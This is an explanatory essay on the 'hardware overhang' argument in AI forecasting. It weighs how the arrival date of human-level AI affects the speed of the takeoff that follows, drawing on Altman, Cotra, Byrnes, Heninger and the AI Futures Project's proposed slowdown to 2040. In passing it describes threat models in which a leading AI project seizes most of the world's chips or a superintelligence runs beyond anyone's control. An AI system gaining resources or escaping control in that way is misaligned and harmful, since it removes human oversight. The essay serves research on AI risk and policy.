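Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, used the argument in 2023 to explain the company's strategy. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", where takeoff is the period from the first AGI to more powerful successors. They expected an earlier AGI to bring a slower takeoff because there would be less of an overhang.

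### Thirty-two times as many copies

Suppose that today's computers could run 100,000 copies of a human-level AI if anyone knew how to build it, and that computing capacity doubles every year. If discovering how to build it takes another five years, capacity will have grown 32-fold, and 3.2 million copies could start work on the first day instead of 100,000.

With 32 times as many copies, progress would be less than 32 times as fast. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. On that estimate, 32 times the computing power would make it about 11 times as fast, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about a month.

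In this example, the delay gives people five more years before human-level AI arrives and 11 fewer months afterwards. The delay leaves them worse prepared only if a month after arrival is worth at least five and a half months before it. This is possible because researchers could study the actual system and governments could respond to dangers they had seen. In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom also argues that time is most valuable soon after AGI becomes possible. But he concludes that developers should often pause for some months or a few years at that point, which does not require AGI to arrive early.

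The size of the overhang depends on why human-level AI is late. If each copy needs 32 times as much computing power as people thought, five years of doubling only makes up the difference, and the developer can still run just 100,000 copies. If AI is late because chips have stopped improving, there may be no overhang either. A commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* noted that people describe two different cases as ten-year timelines. Researchers might work on AI for ten years before they succeed, or they might stop for ten years and then build it almost at once, using chips that have improved in the meantime.

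The same commenter pointed out that an early arrival can also leave a lot of hardware to exploit, because developers have not yet used as much computing power as they could. Suppose the largest AI project uses 1% of the world's AI chips today and will use half of them in five years. A project that reaches human-level AI today could in principle grow a hundredfold by taking over the rest, while one that reaches it in five years could only double, though it would end up with more chips in total.

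### What the hardware was doing before

The chips built during a delay would already be running the AI of the time. AI Impacts' reply about copying software, that a new system mostly replaces copies of a slightly worse one, therefore applies to them. If 3.2 million copies of the old system each did 90% as much useful work as a human-level AI, replacing them all with human-level AI would raise the total by only 11%. If each did 1% as much, the total would rise a hundredfold.

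The overhang argument therefore needs the new system to be much better than the old one. A late date alone is not enough to make the aftermath abrupt. But if the missing piece is an idea, the idea provides the jump and the hardware multiplies its effect.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends a version of that case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). In the version of the "brain in the box" scenario he discusses, AI far exceeds human ability and needs very little computing power. He answers the objection, also raised by Christiano, that somebody would already have found such an idea. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples include the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, though far fewer people work on baseball bats than on AI.

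If human-level AI needed as little computing power as in that scenario, the overhang would already be enormous. Even if it needed a great deal, whoever built it could probably run many copies with the computing power used to develop it. AI Impacts describes three uses of computing power: searching for a design that works, training a system, and running it. Searching usually takes much more than training, and training much more than running.

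*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025), from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against racing on the grounds that, whatever the year, the computers used to train an AI can then run large numbers of fast-thinking AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a quick succession of smarter AIs would teach people how to build safe ones, since nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want.

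Cotra and Piper estimate in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a company whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that if those AIs did AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. If human-level AI arrived later, the workforce would be even larger. An earlier arrival would avoid abrupt change afterwards only if the smaller workforce made much slower progress.

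### Early AI attracts investment in chips

Trying to reach human-level AI sooner can also increase the hardware available when it arrives. Another commenter on the LessWrong post noted that Altman was raising money for AI chip manufacturing, which would add to the computing power he had said was dangerous to accumulate. The commenter suspected that Altman was using the overhang argument to justify what he already wanted to do.

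Suppose that without a push, human-level AI would arrive in five years and computing capacity would double each year, for a 32-fold increase. Now suppose a push to build it sooner attracts enough investment that capacity triples each year. If AI then arrives in three years, capacity will have grown 27-fold, slightly less than without the push. If it arrives in four years, capacity will have grown 81-fold, so the earlier date brings the larger overhang.

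Investment has grown quickly since 2023. Four large technology companies planned a 77% rise in capital spending for 2026, which shows how much hardware useful early AI can lead companies to buy. This does not settle whether Altman was wrong, because others might have invested as much without OpenAI's products. But anyone arguing for moving quickly has to account for the extra chips that get made as a result.

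### Would AI catch up after a pause?

A pause in AI research would be the simplest way to build an overhang, provided chips continued to improve. In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman asks whether a leading developer that stopped enlarging its training runs would later resume at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been. If training runs had been growing fivefold a year, a developer that caught up immediately after a two-year pause would start a run 25 times as large as its last one, while a developer that resumed at the old rate would stay two years behind. Stein-Perlman expects an outcome somewhere in between.

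Under AI Impacts' formula, catching up to the old trend would not count as a jump, but people who had spent two years with the older systems would still have to deal with two years of progress at once.

For *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for cases in which something external, such as a war or a ban, stopped a technology while its main inputs kept improving. He found one partial example, the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Engines kept improving, and military aircraft got jet engines. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again.

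Heninger suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments find it easier to impose rules than to remove them, and seldom remove them completely. Scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for instance, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, who may not return when it ends. And if AI companies buy fewer chips during a pause, chipmakers have less reason to improve them. If capacity grew by 30% a year instead of doubling every year, it would rise 3.7-fold over a five-year pause rather than 32-fold.

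A reader of AI Impacts' blog replied that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. If a pause covers only the training of new models, companies will still buy chips to run existing ones. Reed reports one interviewee's view that a pause need not stop economic growth, because people could spend years learning to make fuller use of current AI. That wider use would also help keep up demand for chips.

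Heninger's search is also less relevant if AI is late because an idea is missing than if a government has stopped it. He set aside technologies that stalled for technical reasons, but some of them caught up quickly. Progress in optical cables paused because the next generation needed three design changes at once. When engineers had made all three, performance rose rapidly to the old trend and stayed on it for another decade. An AI field waiting for several ideas to come together would be in a fairly similar position, although the cables improved mostly because of better designs rather than accumulated inputs.

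### A slowdown until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a slowdown that would let a lot of hardware accumulate. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think that people can't prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but can delay it until the world is ready. In the project's *AI 2040*, which sets out "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors give something like this plan a 5 to 20% chance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

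Under Plan A, software progress pauses from about 2030 while the world keeps building computers. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson objects that the added computing power would make a later intelligence explosion faster. The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the plan, and a year of progress would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be around 600 times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day.

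Companies would also publish new algorithms that the agreement barred them from using, so a country that broke the agreement could adopt them all at once. And the accumulated hardware could make possible an explosion that a shortage of computing power might otherwise have prevented. Davidson worries that the prospect of such a quick victory would make the agreement unstable, because each side would fear that the other might move first.

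Zvi points out in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the AI Futures Project anticipated the problem. Under Plan A, each country keeps nearly all its data centres where the other can destroy them, and its chips stop working unless the other country keeps sending permission. Davidson doubts this would deter cheating. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to destroy an important part of both economies, and might lose the race anyway.

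He suggests pausing hardware instead and letting software improve slowly, which would leave much less hardware to exploit if the agreement failed. But software is easier to steal than a data centre, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones whose reasoning people can't follow. He is unsure which plan is better, but leans towards starting with the hardware pause because governments could add computers later, but would find it very hard to give up ones they had already built.

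Shorter pauses would create much smaller overhangs. Computing power grows about fivefold a year in the early part of Plan A. At that rate, it would grow by about 6% during the two-week wait that Anthropic plans for its new models, and by half in the three months or so that a leading developer could pause today before a competitor caught up. Bostrom finds that kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends on its own. He lists an overhang among the ways a longer pause could go wrong. In his most extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on ordinary consumer hardware, where nobody can control it.

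### Before human level and after it

A later date can reduce the jump needed to reach human level but make the change that follows more abrupt. In the earlier example with a thirty-year gap, moving the date from ten years away to thirty removed the need for a twenty-year jump. If computing capacity doubled every year, those twenty extra years would also allow about a million times as many copies of the AI to run.

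A late date for human-level AI does not guarantee a smooth rise, even though it makes one possible where an early date may require a jump. For example, if AI progresses at half its past rate for thirty years, ordinary progress covers only as much of the gap to human level as fifteen years at the past rate would have, and a missing idea has to supply the rest in one jump.

People who agree on the date can also differ widely about the aftermath. In the Planned Obsolescence post on short timelines, Cotra imagines that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by mid-2028. She then asks how much progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year, measured in years of progress at the old human pace.

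On the fast view, AI spends some months improving itself while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within months, weeks or even days, it produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical production of chips and everything else it depends on, so progress builds up over several years. Cotra suspects that most people sceptical of the risk from AI expect neither, and think that automated science might speed up research modestly or merely keep it from slowing down. Many of them now expect AGI soon, so their disagreement with people who fear it is more about what it will do than when it will come.

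| Arrival of human-level AI | Gradual aftermath | Abrupt aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Many sceptics of AI risk, as Planned Obsolescence describes them | *AI 2027* |
| Late | The typical answers in the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite | Davidson's 2023 estimates |

OpenAI's 2023 strategy favoured an early and gradual transition as the safest, which is different from predicting one. In AI 2027, superhuman coders lead to superintelligence within months. The survey's median dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour are 69 years apart, which suggests a very gradual aftermath if we take the answers at face value. Davidson expected full automation around 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of that. Byrnes' scenario would also be late and abrupt if the missing idea took decades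 to find.

The overhang argument poses the biggest problem for people who expect human-level AI to arrive late and change to be gradual afterward. If a chip shortage would make that change slow, decades of chip production could end the shortage before human-level AI arrives. To keep both expectations, they need a limit that extra computers would not remove, such as the time it takes to run physical experiments, build factories or change laws.
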